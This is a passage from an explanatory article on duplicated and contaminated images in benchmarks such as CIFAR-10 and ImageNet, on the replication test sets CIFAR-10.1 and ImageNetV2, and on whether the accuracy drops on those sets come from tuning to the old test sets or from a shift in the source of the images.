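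ResNet-110's error rate was therefore about three times as high on the replacements as on the images that stayed. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% interval around 16% runs from roughly 12% to 20%. If the network made errors on the removed images, its error rate on the replacements was even higher, because removing those images also removed the errors. The same method gives the other five networks error rates of at least 9% to 16% on the replacements, compared with 4% to 6% on the remaining images.

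If the replacements had been only as hard as the other images, ResNet-110 would have made about 18 errors on them, and its error would have risen by about 0.2 points instead of 0.51. On CIFAR-100, harder replacements explain a smaller share of the rise. The network's error was between 35% and 38% on the replacements and about 28% on the images that stayed, so copies account for roughly 2.3 to 2.6 points of the 3.19-point rise.

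Barz and Denzler say they took care not to introduce a bias, but the cause of the difference is uncertain. Krizhevsky's students may already have taken many of the clearest pictures for each search term. The removed images might also have been just as hard without their copies, in which case copying caused the whole gap. But few of the removed CIFAR-10 images were cats, which networks often confuse with dogs, so I would not expect the removed images to be unusually hard.

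The effect also depends on the number of copies, and ciFAIR-10 still contains some that Barz and Denzler missed. Assuming that ResNet-110 gets every copied image right and that the others are equally hard, copies lower its CIFAR-10 error by 0.16 points if there are 286 of them, 0.27 points if there are Whitton's 482, and 0.46 points if there are 800.

### Copies with a different label

Copies in the training set do not always raise the score, because many of those in ImageNet have a different label from the test image. Ramos and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, classified 80.4% of all validation images correctly. Of the 1,680 validation images with an identical or nearly identical training image, 812 had the same label as their copy, and the network got 96.1% of these right. The other 868 had a different label, and it got only 31.0% of those right.

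Leaving out all 1,680 images raised the network's accuracy to 81.0%, so the copies slightly lowered the ImageNet score. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the training labels and repeated them. That probably explains much of the result, but a picture that annotators gave two different labels is often ambiguous, and a network that had never seen it might also do badly on it.

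### What a single training image contributes

The most direct way to measure the effect of a copy is to train the same network with and without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, did this for all pairs of training and test images at once. They define the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ as

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ in training}\,]-\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ left out}\,]$$

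where the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the network's starting values. An influence of 0.5 means that including image $i$ makes a correct answer on image $j$ 50 percentage points more likely.

Measuring each training image's influence by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so any one image was used to train about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200. They estimated its influence on a test image as the first group's accuracy on that test image minus the second group's. The same 4,000 networks provide the estimates for every pair of training and test images. The method also measures memorisation, which is how much more often networks give a training image its label when they were trained on it than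 when they were not.

They then looked for same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, 1,641 in ImageNet and 35 in MNIST. The CIFAR-100 pairs involve 888 test images, 774 of which each depend on a single training image.

The 888 are not the same set as the 891 test images for which Barz and Denzler found a copy in training, although the numbers are almost equal. Feldman and Zhang inspected their pairs and found that those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were different photographs that looked very similar.

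Feldman and Zhang trained 100 ResNet-50 models without these training images, which make up at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 matching test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The 45% figure can't be generalized to all test images with copies in training, because the researchers selected ones that networks often get wrong without the matching training image, which leaves out easy images.

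Feldman and Zhang regard near-duplicates as artefacts of data collection, but they think memorisation is useful. Feldman argued in 2019 that natural image collections contain many subtypes with very few examples each. If the training set has only one picture of an unusual kind of lawn mower, a network that memorises it will do better on other mowers of that kind. The network cannot distinguish such a picture from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

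A network that gets a test image right because it memorised a different photograph of a similar object has learned something that applies to new pictures from the same source. This weakens the critics' objection to memorisation, though their objection to copies still applies.

### Separating copies from a smaller training set

Removing copies from the training set also leaves the model with less to learn from, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with the test images. Zhang and colleagues, who study programs that rate image captions, deal with this by comparing two changes. Let $M_{\mathrm{rel}}$ be a program trained on the released data and $M_{\mathrm{ded}}$ the same program trained without the duplicates. With $s$ for the score on the duplicated or the other test examples, the effect of duplication is

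$$\Delta=\left[s_{\mathrm{dup}}(M_{\mathrm{rel}})-s_{\mathrm{dup}}(M_{\mathrm{ded}})\right]-\left[s_{\mathrm{oth}}(M_{\mathrm{rel}})-s_{\mathrm{oth}}(M_{\mathrm{ded}})\right]$$

Having less training data lowers both scores of $M_{\mathrm{ded}}$, so this general loss largely cancels out. The design also accounts for duplicated examples being easier or harder than the others. Comparing the two groups within one model does not.

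Larson and Leach tested for the same problem in their malware images by varying the training set while keeping the test set fixed. They removed every training image related to a test image, then trained some models on one image per group of near-duplicates and others on random images together with their duplicates. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups, and adding duplicates did not restore the random split's higher score. They conclude that the random split had scored higher because test images had copies in the training set. For Dumpware10, the benchmark with the smallest deduplicated training set, the drop was 1.30 points with an uncertainty of 1.44, too small to distinguish from chance.

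### Models that learned from the web

Many image classifiers now start from a model already trained on a much larger collection, often gathered from the web. This pretraining data can include a benchmark's test images even if the benchmark's own split is clean. Several groups have measured accuracy before and after leaving out the test images they found in the pretraining data.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on CIFAR. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) used JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, and tested on ImageNet. Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 400 million captioned images from LAION, a web collection.

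| Pretraining data | Test set | Test images found in the pretraining data | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 137 (1.4%) | 98.04% | 98.02% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 229 (2.3%) | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| JFT-300M | ImageNet | 5,536 (11.1%) | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| LAION | ImageNet | 2,281 (4.6%) | 54.18% | 53.54% |

Near-copies raise the score by at most 0.64 points, even where one test image in nine has a near-copy. One likely reason is that images in JFT-300M and LAION don't come with their ImageNet labels, so memorising one helps less than memorising a labelled copy. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which also used JFT-300M, reports that near-duplicates "barely affect the results".

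OpenCLIP was right on 67.7% of the 2,281 images it had probably seen, compared with 54.8% of the same number of random images. That difference may overstate the effect of having seen them, because pictures that appear in several places on the web may be clearer or more typical than others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, lists this kind of difference between overlapping images and the rest as a weakness of its own analysis. On Kinetics-700, a benchmark of video clips, CLIP's accuracy was 20% lower on the overlapping examples because they were a different kind of image.

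The CLIP paper examined 35 test sets and found no overlap with CLIP's training data in nine. Overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points in only seven. The highest overlap was 21.5%, in Country211, which was built from a photo collection that CLIP had partly trained on. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls this analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. The 2024 paper could check only part of CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released in full.

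### Training CLIP without look-alikes

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues used a more compute-intensive method and retrained CLIP. CLIP does far better than networks trained on ImageNet on unusual test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. The researchers suspected that this was because the LAION training set held many similar drawings. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set. CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches least similar to anything in LAION and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

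They used the ImageNet training set as a yardstick. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to $t$ than that. With $s$ for the similarity of two images, measured by a CLIP network, they removed a training image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

The study started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added the ImageNet training images. It removed images so that the remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. It trained a new CLIP model for each of the six test sets and one for all six together.

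| Test set | Images removed for this test set | Accuracy before | After removal for this test set | After removal for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
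| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |

The loss was 5.4 points on sketches, 3.4 points on renditions and almost nothing on the other four test sets. A network trained only on ImageNet that scored 68% on the validation set would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.78% there, so similar images could explain only a small part of its advantage.

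A year later, the same five researchers and two new colleagues reached a different result. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the earlier study had removed look-alikes of particular test images but left in millions of other renditions, such as drawings and paintings, which made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build a collection of 57 million images that was almost entirely photographs.

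CLIP trained on those photographs scored 17.8% on cleaned-up rendition test sets, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images. On photographs, it scored slightly higher than the LAION-trained model, 39.7% against 37.0%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the score on renditions rose to 40.8%. Copies and close look-alikes of the test images had added a few points, while other pictures in the same style added more than 20. Removing duplicates from a benchmark does not remove this second advantage.

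### Recent checks for test images in training data

*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) describes a search for 25,417 test images in three web collections. Software flagged 1,195 pairs as possible matches, but a manual check confirmed only 15 overlapping images. Removing those images changed the average score of each of three models by at most 0.02 points.

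Medical images are even easier to mistake for copies. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found that 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, had an extremely close match among published medical figures. The share was 4.2% when a different network was used to measure similarity. People checked every flagged image and found that the matches were scans of different patients, taken with the same technique and from the same angle.

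Outsiders cannot search the training data of many commercial models, so they have to infer from a model's answers whether it has seen the test. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) took open models that answer questions about images and deliberately trained them on popular benchmarks, so that they knew which models had seen the test. Existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results on these models. Their own method makes controlled changes to the benchmark's questions and images and checks whether a model can still answer. The contaminated models often could not.

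## What happened when researchers collected new test sets

Removing copies from an old test set leaves most of its pictures in place, and model builders have had years to adapt to those. A new test set drawn from the same source avoids both the copies and the adaptation. Recht and colleagues collected CIFAR-10.1 as a new test set for CIFAR-10 in 2018, and ImageNetV2 for ImageNet a year later. Both are replication test sets, meaning the team repeated each benchmark's original collection procedure as closely as it could. Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by roughly 10 to 14 on ImageNetV2.

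The team chose these two benchmarks because researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. If heavy reuse of a test set inflates scores, it should have done so there. In 2017, CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and its small size lets almost any group try hundreds of model variants. The makers of both benchmarks had also described their procedures in enough detail for others to follow most of the steps.

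### Repeating the CIFAR-10 procedure

Krizhevsky's students had not used all the Tiny Images pictures listed under their search nouns, so Recht and colleagues could look for more under the same nouns. They used only the 25 most common nouns in each class. Training teaches a model little about kinds of pictures that are rare in the training set, so including too many of them would have made the new test set unintentionally harder.

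Two members of the team then took the roles of the 2009 students and researchers. For each noun, Author A looked at the CIFAR-10 pictures in a software tool and picked similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, following Krizhevsky's instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. Author B reviewed them all and removed any that seemed unclear or seemed to break the instructions, which is partly a subjective judgment. When a noun had too few pictures left, Author A collected more.

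A had to look at every picture in Tiny Images for only one noun, "alley cat", which accounts for less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10. So the supply of usable pictures had not run out, although the students could still have taken the clearest ones first.

The team drew its final set at random from the approved candidates, keeping each noun's share close to its share in CIFAR-10. Stealth bombers, for example, make up 0.92% of CIFAR-10 and 0.94% of the new set (about 19 pictures). The team then looked for near-duplicates within the new set and between it and the old training and test sets. A person examined the ten closest old pictures for each new one. The team replaced any copy with another picture for the same noun and checked again, until it found no more copies.

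The team aimed to collect 2,000 pictures, a fifth the size of the original test set. That was enough because they were interested only in accuracy gaps clearly larger than one percentage point. A bigger set would have needed more pictures from nouns that had few good ones left.

Recht and colleagues ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished. If they had known which pictures the models got wrong, they could have unintentionally favoured those, which would have caused part of any drop in accuracy. The models' code was already public, so the models could not have been tuned to the new pictures either.

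Ships made up 8% of the new set, compared with 10% of CIFAR-10, because the rarer nouns that the team had left out belong disproportionately to ships. The team later built a second version with exactly 200 pictures per class, drawn from the top 50 nouns. Weaker models scored about 0.3 points higher on it, and the best model's drop did not change.

### Scores on CIFAR-10.1

The 2018 preprint covers 30 models and the 2019 paper covers 34. The team used other researchers' published code for the neural networks. It also tested random features, an older method that uses small patches cut from images as fixed filters and learns only how to combine the results. The table gives accuracies in percent for five of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. AutoAugment and Cutout both alter training pictures, and Cutout does so by blanking out part of each one.

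| Model | CIFAR-10 test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 (98.1 to 98.6) | 95.5 (94.5 to 96.4) | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 (96.8 to 97.4) | 93.0 (91.8 to 94.1) | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 (95.5 to 96.3) | 89.7 (88.3 to 91.0) | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 (93.0 to 93.9) | 85.2 (83.5 to 86.7) | 8.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 (84.9 to 86.3) | 73.1 (71.1 to 75.1) | 12.5 |

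The two intervals are far apart for every model in the table, so chance cannot explain the drops. ResNet-110 scored about the same on the new pictures as random features had scored on the old ones. Recht and colleagues say the loss for networks of this type amounts to several years of progress on CIFAR-10.

The best models lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by the largest factor. PyramidNet's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

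### A second replication of CIFAR-10

Shangyun Lu, Bradley Nott and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Harder or Different?* (2020) with CIFAR-10.2, a dataset also drawn from Tiny Images. Its download page, modestyachts' *CIFAR 10.2*, lists 10,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures, each with its search noun and its position in Tiny Images. Researchers can therefore also train a model on the new pictures, which CIFAR-10.1 is too small to allow.

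*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how models cope with changed data, describes CIFAR-10.2 as another close repetition of the original procedure, this time with different annotators. The lower scores came back as well. According to *Deephys* (2023), which introduces a tool for examining individual units of a network, performance on CIFAR-10.2 is 10% lower than on CIFAR-10. (For a network that scores 93%, it hardly matters whether this means percentage points or a relative drop, which would be 9.3 points.)

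A second set of annotators makes it less likely that the first drop was due to the tastes of Authors A and B. But the two replications are not fully independent, because Ludwig Schmidt worked on both and both had to choose from the pictures that Krizhevsky's students had left behind. The *Deephys* researchers also concluded from the models' confusions that CIFAR-10.2 has many more mislabelled and difficult pictures than CIFAR-10, and a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong.

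Tiny Images has been withdrawn, so a third replication from the same source is unlikely. CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the same format, combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet. A lower score on CINIC-10 is less surprising because the added pictures come from a different source.

### How ImageNet was collected

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs in almost 22,000 classes. Like Tiny Images, it takes its classes from WordNet, and each class is a group of synonyms with a short definition. The ImageNet team entered each synonym into several image search engines. To get more pictures, the team added a word from the parent class to the query if that word occurred in the definition, so "whippet" could become "whippet dog". It also translated queries into other languages, such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

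Only about one picture in ten was good enough. The team employed more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk to decide whether each picture showed its class. The number of workers who had to agree before a picture was accepted varied by class.

Most researchers who work with ImageNet use the dataset from its 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the test labels and limited how often each group could submit predictions for scoring. The validation set had no such limits, which helps explain why most papers report accuracy on it instead.

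ImageNet's split is not strictly random. The organisers collected pictures over several years and refreshed the validation and test sets during that time. The training images came from Google, MSN, Yahoo, Flickr and other sources, while nearly all the validation images came from Flickr. An ImageNet score, unlike a CIFAR-10 score, therefore already involves a small change of source between training and testing.

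### Repeating the ImageNet procedure

Recht and colleagues set out to replicate the ImageNet validation set because its images came from a single source and most published scores are based on it. They searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym of each class and began with up to 100 pictures per class.

The team sorted Flickr's results by upload date rather than relevance, because the relevance ranking may use models trained on ImageNet, which would put pictures that are easy for such models to classify at the top. It searched one year of photographs, or two for some classes, starting on July 11, 2012, the day after the final release of the 2012 edition. Searching the years in which ImageNet was collected would have kept the age of the photographs constant, but ImageNet might already have used the good ones, and copies would have been harder to spot. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

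Mechanical Turk workers then saw grids of 48 pictures, with the definition of one class and a link to its Wikipedia page, and selected the pictures that belonged to the class. The instructions, taken from ImageNet's, were to disregard clutter and whether the object was partly hidden, and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each grid. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

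Every grid included at least six images from the original ImageNet validation set, three from the grid's target class and three from a similar one. The team hid their web addresses and resized the new images to match, so workers could not easily tell old from new. The old images let the team measure how often its own workers accepted the original validation set and aim for the same rate with the new images. The team needed this comparison because it could not bring back the workers of 2010 to 2012, and ImageNet's publications do not give the agreement thresholds for each class.

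A single average rate would have hidden large differences between classes. Workers nearly always agreed about African elephants, whose validation images mostly had selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1. They often confused "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with a fingernail, and accepted far fewer of that class's images. The team therefore matched each class separately, in three steps:

1. Sort the old validation images of a class into five bins by selection frequency, from 0 to 0.2 up to 0.8 to 1.
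2. Calculate what share of the images falls into each bin.
3. Draw ten new pictures for the class at random, with the same shares from each bin.

If 60% of a class's old images were in the top bin and 40% in the next, the new set would get six pictures from the first bin and four from the second. When a bin ran out of pictures, the team took one from a higher bin. These replacements made up 0.8% of the new set and made it slightly easier.

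The result is the matched version of ImageNetV2, with 10,000 pictures and an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old images. (The team also made two versions from pictures that workers accepted more often, on which models did better. "ImageNetV2 score" usually means the matched version, as it does here.)

Checking for copies took more care than in CIFAR-10, because sorting by date brings in many photographs of the same event. The class for the gymnastics horizontal bar, for instance, filled with similar shots from the 2012 Olympics. For each candidate image, software found the 30 closest images by pixel distance, by SSIM and by the features of a neural network, and people checked the closest pairs.

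Finally, the researchers compared every picture with a sample of old validation images from the same class. In one draft, about half of the pictures of great white sharks showed models rather than live animals. The researchers replaced wrong, blurry and untypical pictures, and stopped after 33 rounds, still without having run a classifier. Removing mistakes should make a test set easier, so that cannot have caused the drop in scores. The review could have changed the mix of pictures in some other way, but the drop also appeared with the first draft.

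### Scores on ImageNetV2

The table gives top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first answer. AlexNet started the field's shift to deep learning in 2012, PNASNet was the best model in the study, and Fisher vectors are a method from before that shift.

| Model | ImageNet validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 (82.5 to 83.2) | 72.2 (71.3 to 73.1) | 10.7 |
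| ResNet-152 | 78.3 (77.9 to 78.7) | 67.0 (66.1 to 67.9) | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 (73.8 to 74.6) | 61.9 (60.9 to 62.8) | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 (56.1 to 57.0) | 44.0 (43.0 to 45.0) | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 (34.7 to 35.5) | 24.1 (23.2 to 24.9) | 11.0 |

PNASNet did worse on the new pictures than VGG-19, a 2014 design, had done on the old ones. Recht and colleagues make a similar comparison with top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The best model's score fell from 96% to 90%. ImageNet competition winners had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop amounts to about five years of progress.

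ImageNet models coped no better than CIFAR-10 models, although the team had thought they might because they train on about 24 times as many images with roughly 100 times as many pixels each. PNASNet lost more than three times as many percentage points of accuracy as the best CIFAR-10 model, but its error rate grew by a smaller factor, from 17.1% to 27.8%.

The published scores on both benchmarks overestimated how accurate models would be on new test sets collected by carefully repeating the same procedure. Critics of the random split had predicted this, but the drops in accuracy alone do not show why it happened.

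### No new test set for SVHN

No one appears to have made a replication test set for SVHN. It would be harder to make than the others, because an outside team would need Street View pictures from similar places and a detector that finds the same kinds of signs.

The nearest thing to a new SVHN test set is a new split of the existing digits. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023), Xiao, Zenn and Bamler found that SVHN's training and test digits come from different distributions, which fits the difference in digits per sign between the two subsets. The mismatch distorts the evaluation of generative models, which learn what the images look like, but the researchers report that it does not harm classification. This is partly reassuring for people who use SVHN to compare classifiers, though it does not show how those classifiers would do on house numbers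 photographed by someone else.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest models score higher than those in the two tables above. It is hard to say how much higher on CIFAR-10.1, because recent papers seldom seem to report classifier accuracy on it. *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) uses the set to test a statistical method and gives 4 to 10 points as the typical drop for classifiers, the same range as in the 2018 preprint. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) uses it to test a method for detecting unexpected patterns in scientific data, and the method finds a clear difference between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10. Neither paper gives new classifier scores.

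Researchers still use ImageNetV2 regularly. *U-JEPA* (November 2026), which presents a new way to train models on images and text, includes the matched version among its tests. The best sources for scores are three papers that compare large image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Researchers commonly turn an encoder into a classifier in one of two ways. In a linear probe, they leave the encoder unchanged and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet's training images. In zero-shot classification, they do no further training. The model has already learned to match pictures with captions, and it picks the class name that best fits the picture.

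*DINOv3* (2025) gives linear-probe results for very large encoders, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) gives them for smaller ones. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives zero-shot results. The table compares some of these results with PNASNet's.

| Model | Method | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (2018) | trained on ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
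| SigLIP 2, base size | linear probe | 82.0 | 73.0 | 8.9 |
| DINOv3, base size | linear probe | 83.6 | 74.9 | 8.6 |
| DINOv3, largest | linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | linear probe | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| Perception Encoder, large | zero-shot | 83.5 | 77.9 | 5.6 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 |
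| Perception Encoder, largest | zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 |

The gap has narrowed from nearly 11 points to between 5 and 8 for the strongest of these models. Some of the narrowing comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to have a smaller gap. But the gap is also smaller among models with about the same validation score as PNASNet. The base-size DINOv3 loses 8.6 points and the large Perception Encoder loses 5.6. Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is less than one point either way.

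PNASNet made 1.6 times as many errors on the new pictures as on the old ones. Linear probes have not improved on this ratio, which was also 1.6 for the largest DINOv3 and was 1.7 for the largest Perception Encoder. Only the zero-shot models did clearly better, at about 1.4.

The table lists the largest Perception Encoder twice, once zero-shot and once with a final layer trained on ImageNet. The training raised its validation score by 3.9 points but its ImageNetV2 score by only 1.4. The two results come from different research groups, so the comparison is rough. I suspect the final layer learns patterns specific to ImageNet, such as which of two overlapping labels its annotators preferred, and that these help less on pictures other people chose. The *DINOv3* researchers also used the validation set to choose the settings of their probes, which would tend to raise the validation score slightly.

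Another reason for caution about the newer scores is that the models may have trained on some of the ImageNetV2 photographs. Recht and colleagues could be sure that no model in their study had been tuned on the new pictures, but the photographs come from public Flickr pages and the set has been online since 2019. The Perception Encoder, for example, learned from 5.4 billion captioned images from public sources. Any effect is probably small, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 hardly changed when they removed similar pictures from its training data.

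## Why accuracy fell on the new test sets

A model can lose accuracy on a new test set because the new pictures happen to be hard, because researchers tuned the model to the old test pictures, or because the new pictures come from a slightly different source. Recht and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum with a term for each cause. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the sources behind them. The model's error rises by

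$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_D-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The adaptivity gap is how much the old test score overstates accuracy on images from the old source. Near-copies of test images in the training set also contribute to this gap, because they make the model depend on the test images, but they explain at most one of the eight percentage points that a typical network lost on CIFAR-10. The distribution gap is the change in error when the source of the images changes, and it would remain even if both test sets were infinitely large.

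Sampling error doesn't explain the drops in accuracy, which were far larger than the 95% confidence intervals on both new test sets. ImageNet models lost about 11 percentage points, but even a 99.99% confidence interval for 10,000 images extends at most two points either way.

The other two terms are harder to separate because both contain $L_D$, which nobody can compute. A single model's scores on the original and new test sets don't show how much each term contributes to the drop in accuracy. Researchers have therefore compared many models, or looked for test data where one term must be close to zero.

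### Tuning to the old test set

If reuse of the test set had inflated scores, it should have inflated the newest models' scores most, because those models came after the most rounds of tuning on the same pictures. In the extreme case, test accuracy would rise from year to year while accuracy on new pictures from the same source stayed flat, and the newest models would lose most of their lead on a new test set.

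Recht and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the old test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra percentage point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. Shake-Shake with Cutout, one of the best CIFAR-10 models, led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the old test set and by 7.8 on the new one. They conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the new test images come from a somewhat different distribution than the old ones.

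They acknowledge a gap in this argument. If reusing the test set had raised every model's score by the same amount, say three points, the newer models would keep their whole lead on the new test set and every score would simply fall by that amount. Detecting this would require a new test set that is truly i.i.d. with the old one.

A second weakness is that harder pictures widen the gaps between models, which can hide overfitting. Suppose the new pictures double every model's error rate, so that two models with true error rates of 6% and 5% have error rates of 12% and 10% on them. Suppose also that the better model had overfitted and showed an error of 4% on the old test set. Its lead would be two points on both sets, with no sign of diminishing returns, although half of its lead on the old set came from overfitting. So a slope of 1 is reassuring only if the new pictures are no harder than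 the old ones. The slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence against overfitting, but how much stronger depends on how far difficulty alone would have widened the gaps.

Recht and colleagues ran a more direct check by retuning a VGG network. They tried a grid of 175 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, such as how large a step the algorithm takes at each update. The best combination raised accuracy on the new pictures from 85.25% to 85.84%. If the old settings had suited the old test pictures in particular, retuning should have recovered much more of the eight lost points.

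Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a researcher can gain by tuning hyperparameters on the test set. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 30 random splits for each of eight network designs. On each split they trained the network with 30 random hyperparameter settings. They then picked one setting by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test images.

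Picking by test score instead of validation score raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the design, which is about half the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10.1, the two picks scored the same within the noise. Smaller test sets were easier to overfit. On three language tasks with 2,767 to 9,594 examples in total across training, validation and test, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points.

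Fregonara and colleagues call random search a weak form of adaptation because each try ignores the results of earlier ones, whereas researchers have built on each other's CIFAR-10 scores for years. Still, the 0.2-point gain from thirty random settings is much smaller than the eight-point drop. Evidence on validation sets is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reexamined past tuning experiments and found that continued tuning on the same validation data had led to a worse choice in about 40% of runs.

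### New test data from the same source

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no reserve of unused test pictures that could settle the matter, but some other benchmarks do.

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test data. The organisers use a separate part only once, for the final ranking. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which also tries to estimate overfitting to test sets, describes these final test sets as fresh and identically distributed, so the distribution gap is zero. If scores fall systematically from the public part to the final part, adaptation is the natural explanation.

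*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final results of 120 such competitions, covering many kinds of data, models and scoring rules, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, calls this result deeply surprising, given that thousands of teams may take part in the same contest.

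Kaggle competitions are an imperfect stand-in for CIFAR-10. They usually last a few months, and entrants see scores but never the test labels, whereas CIFAR-10's test labels have been public since 2009.

MNIST comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning models to the test set. Its creators published only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits, and the other 50,000 were later lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the whole test set from the NIST originals. For 25 years researchers had been able to tune their models to the published digits, but not to the other 50,000.

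The rebuilt images may differ slightly from the published ones, so Yadav and Bottou tested well-known algorithms on three sets: the published 10,000 digits, their reconstructions of those digits, and the 50,000 lost ones. Any difference in accuracy between the published digits and their reconstructions must come from the rebuilding. A difference between the reconstructed 10,000 and the lost 50,000 could come from a quarter of a century of reusing the published digits.

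Yadav and Bottou found that error rates on the lost MNIST digits were "slightly off", while the order of the classifiers remained broadly reliable. The lost digits allow fairly precise measurement: at an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points on 10,000 independent digits and 0.04 on 50,000. But the digits come in clusters by writer, so a small difference may reflect who the writers were rather than reuse of the test set. Yadav and Bottou call their results limited, and conclude that a shifting source of data is "far more dangerous than overusing an adequately distributed testing set".

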